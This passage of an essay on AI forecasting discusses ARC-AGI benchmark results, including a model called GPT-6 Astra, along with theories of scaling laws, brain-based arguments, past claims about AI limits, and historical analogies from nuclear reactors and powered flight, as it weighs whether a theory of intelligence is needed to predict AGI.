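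ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with tasks that combine several rules. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of small games without instructions or stated goals. An AI beats ARC-AGI-3 if it needs no more actions than people do in games it has never seen, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The latest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

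| Test | Early scores of leading models | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0–2% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (spring 2026) | 100% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 8% in early July 2026. It reached 30% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% on September 2. When the test came out, Chollet said that a rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By his standard, the rise in scores was real progress.

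ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more. Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but only 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to write down. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

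#### What the perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, because the test games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had warned that such tests may measure talent for one kind of puzzle. The leaderboard partly supports this worry. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on the first test and 81.7% on the second, but 2.6% on the third. So the third test measures something the first two miss, and a fourth might measure something all three miss.

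A larger problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in the new game, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all relevant experience. Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and had possibly practiced on similar games. It may therefore be inefficient by Chollet's definition despite its perfect efficiency in the test. Nobody can calculate the full quantity, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, as K does, but rough comparisons are possible. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

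Chollet's theory supplies a criterion for AGI and something to measure, but his predictions about which methods would fail did much worse. Because he considered language models a dead end, he once said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Descendants of those models have now nearly solved all three tests. He was more accurate about what a solution would look like. In 2019 he expected it to write small programs that describe each task, and Astra does something similar when it reduces a game to logical rules in its own shorthand. In a version of the test that let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver and a model of the guards' patrols.

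### Why scaling laws hold

Scaling laws are the most reliable regularities in AI, so an explanation of them might be the beginning of a theory. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. Suppose the training data vary in d independent ways, which makes them points in a space of d dimensions. A network with N parameters can divide this space into roughly N cells and fit a simple function in each. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the squared error grows with the fourth power of the width, as it does for smooth functions, then

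removable error ∝ N^(−4/d).

Using ten times as many parameters cuts the removable error by 17% in a task with 50 dimensions and by 60% in a task with ten. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relation most clearly in artificial tasks whose dimension they could control. It would explain why adding parameters helps so little in language, but it predicts only the average error, not particular abilities.

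In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) offer an account that does include abilities. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which a network learns in order of how often they help. If the k-th most useful piece helps with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), the error that remains after the network has learned n pieces is proportional to n^(−α). The average error therefore falls smoothly even though each ability appears suddenly. They demonstrated this pattern on an artificial set of puzzles, but the pieces are harder to identify in a real language model.

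On this account, a forecaster can learn little from the average. If α is 0.08, learning the thousandth piece cuts the remaining error by less than 0.01%. No one would notice that on a chart, even if the piece were the ability to design a good experiment. To forecast when an ability will appear, we would need to know its place in the order of learning, but so far researchers can identify pieces only after a network has learned them. Reinforcement learning probably changes the order, because it rewards success at tasks instead of good predictions of text.

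Forecasters have still made useful predictions with the looser idea that larger networks with more data gain new abilities without new insights. In 2022 the essayist Gwern used it to predict that AI would master video and audio, and suggested that automated theorem proving might soon advance rapidly. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also records the misses. In the largest, Gwern expected big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models, and the success of ChatGPT proved this wrong within months. The hypothesis was a decent guide to what AI could learn, but it didn't cover how companies would behave.

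### Evidence from the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, has a detailed account of what language models lack. In his view, the cortex and some other parts of the brain begin with almost no knowledge and learn throughout life, guided by inborn drives from older structures such as the brainstem. When a mathematician spends months on a problem, each insight changes the brain slightly, and later insights build on those changes.

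Language models get most of their understanding by imitating human text. After training, their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, stay fixed, so they can keep new ideas only in notes or in the text they are processing. Byrnes thinks this is a poor substitute for updating the weights once new ideas have to build on one another many layers deep. His view is a more specific version of Benson-Tilsen's claim that important ideas are missing.

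Two predictions follow. Language models that worked for decades without human help would not develop whole new fields of knowledge, as humanity did. Once someone discovers a learning algorithm like the brain's, AI will become superhuman with little further research and on modest hardware. Trends in language models would then give almost no warning of AGI. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes guesses that the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away, but stresses that nobody knows.

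Byrnes identifies a component he thinks AI is missing and predicts a resulting failure, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether he is right. Astra's results show that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people, but such a game takes minutes rather than months. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are harder to reconcile with his view, although they still answer questions that people had posed. Gwern predicted in 2022 that continual learning would simply appear if developers kept training large models while the models were in use. According to a later note, research still supports this, but nobody uses the method in practice.

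Developers could compare the two views by giving two teams of agents the same long research project, letting one team's weights change as it worked while the other team only kept notes. If Byrnes is right about notes, the second team should fall further behind as the project depends on more layers of new concepts. If he is also right about imitation, the first team should eventually get stuck too, because training on its own work would not give it the brain's kind of learning.

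Other forecasters use the brain only as proof that general intelligence is possible with certain resources. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) estimates that a network could match the brain with 10^15 operations per second, 10^24 operations for training and as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. Developers already have all of this for most tasks, so they must be missing the right learning algorithm. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one. AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total by 2025. If the number needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to be any order of magnitude between these figures, and total use grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of finding it by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make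 up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Unlike Cotra's biological anchors, this calculation treats the search for a better algorithm as the main uncertainty. But it assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely only because we know so little about the search. A theory of intelligence would replace that assumption.

### Claims about what AI could never do

Theories have also led people to set limits on AI, and many of those limits have since fallen.

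The oldest theory of what computers can do is that they can do only what programmers know how to specify. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but could not originate anything. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used a similar idea in 2013 to estimate which jobs computers would take over. They reasoned that programmers had to write rules for every contingency, so computers would do best at tasks with clear criteria for success. Deep learning refuted the claim about rules, as Erdil points out, because developers now train models to do things that nobody can write rules for. The claim about clear criteria has held up better, though the reason now is that reinforcement learning needs them.

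In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute certain functions, such as whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd or even, unless some of their units take input from the entire picture. The proof still holds. But Minsky and Papert also judged that work on networks with more layers would probably be fruitless, and those networks became the basis of modern AI.

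Another argument concerns systematic thought. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John." Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) described neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC tasks as exactly what their analysis predicts. Eight months later the best networks had almost solved those tasks. The original point may still be correct, but a network can learn an ability in training that its design doesn't guarantee.

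LeCun argued in 2023 that language models were doomed by accumulating errors. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 words would be right less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from an error. A model that repaired 99% of its errors would be right 95% of the time. Reasoning models do often notice mistakes and go back, and they now complete tasks that would be far too long for them if LeCun's formula held.

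#### Planning and reasoning in one step

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan. They reasoned that a model does about the same amount of computation for each word however hard the problem is, so it must be recalling something similar from its training rather than searching for a plan. As evidence, they gave GPT-4 puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved about a third of them, and almost none once the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, because it could write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Kambhampati's group regarded o1-preview as a different kind of system. That is defensible, but a forecast of what AI companies would achieve based on the original argument would have been wrong within two years.

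Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a more precise version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems that fit into a fixed number of parallel steps. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, this excludes some problems in which each step depends on the one before. They later showed that the limit largely disappears when the model can write down intermediate steps.

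*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how much AI can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra probably succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, even when it has to answer immediately. The researchers had earlier predicted only that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because many of the tests were too easy for Astra. It still solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the similar KenKen puzzles, which usually take many steps that depend on earlier ones. These results are consistent with the theorem and show that the weakness it describes is real, but a forecaster can't use the theorem to predict how large a task will fit within the limit.

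#### Novel ideas and slow learning

Such claims can go out of date quickly. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, partly on the grounds that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. AI's results in mathematics made that claim untrue within a year.

Another reason was that AI learns too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of top human players. That is more than 2,500 times as long as those players need, which is at most 23 years on very generous assumptions. This observation has held up better, because models still need huge amounts of training. But the essay inferred that AI could never adapt quickly to anything new, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against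 that.

Like Dreyfus's critique of 1960s AI, the limits that survived apply to particular methods, not to whatever developers build next. Proving a limit can even make it less relevant, because engineers learn what to change.

### Reactors and airplanes

Physicists had a theory of nuclear chain reactions before they built a reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The average number of new splittings that each splitting causes is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. So after the discovery of fission in December 1938, physicists knew they had to measure how many neutrons each splitting releases and how many the surrounding material absorbs. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found a k of 0.87 for its first large test arrangement. The group knew it needed purer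 uranium and graphite, and roughly how much purer.

The theory also gave their trend an endpoint. In a pile of uranium and graphite that is still too small, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Its inverse, 1 − k, falls to zero exactly where the reaction becomes self-sustaining. As Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layer upon layer in 1942, they could plot a quantity like this and read off roughly which layer would be enough. The reactor started on December 2, as they had expected. METR's chart also has a rising line, but nobody knows what point on it corresponds to k = 1.

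Even this theory did not determine a date. German physicists knew it too, but in 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead and had no working reactor when the war ended.

Powered flight is the usual counterexample. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, while Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were still working out the modern theory of lift, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of finite wings came 15 years later. Respected scientists had also used theory to argue against flight. The astronomer Simon Newcomb correctly pointed out that when a machine doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. But this rules out very large airplanes sooner than small ones with light engines.

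The Wrights did have an equation to work from, however, in which lift is proportional to wing area and to the square of speed, and they knew that lift had to equal weight. When their 1901 glider lifted much less than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 small wings, and found that the standard value of one constant was about 50% too high. They could calculate how much lift they needed without being able to explain it. AI developers have good equations for prediction error, but no condition for AGI that corresponds to lift equaling weight.

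### Building AGI without a theory

The strongest objection to waiting for a theory is that engineers may not need one, and the history of flight supports it. Developers have produced every recent advance in AI without agreeing on what intelligence is, and as Demski pointed out, they can fail as often as they like. If they don't need a theory, the lack of one is no reason to expect AGI to take long. If someone did find a correct theory, its effect on when AGI arrives would depend on who read it and what they could afford to build. It might even make AGI arrive sooner by showing developers what to try.

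Both points are right, but a theory could still rule out many dates. In Erdil's calculation, the search for the right algorithm might take anywhere from 10^30 to 10^45 operations, which gives a 20% chance of success by 2030 before any adjustment. If a theory showed that 10^36 would be enough, the same growth in computing power would cover half of the remaining range, and the chance would rise to 50%. If it showed that the search needs more than 10^36, the chance would fall to zero on the same assumptions. Either result would change the forecast more than another year of rising benchmark scores would, though neither would give a year for AGI.

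A partial theory could have some of this value. Erdil thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already partly do, but badly for tasks it can't do at all, because those have no trend to extend. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Forecasters who reasoned from the brain's resources sometimes did better over long periods. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked experts how far their fields had come in 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil's date now looks much more accurate, although his method also assumed that the right software would arrive once the hardware did.
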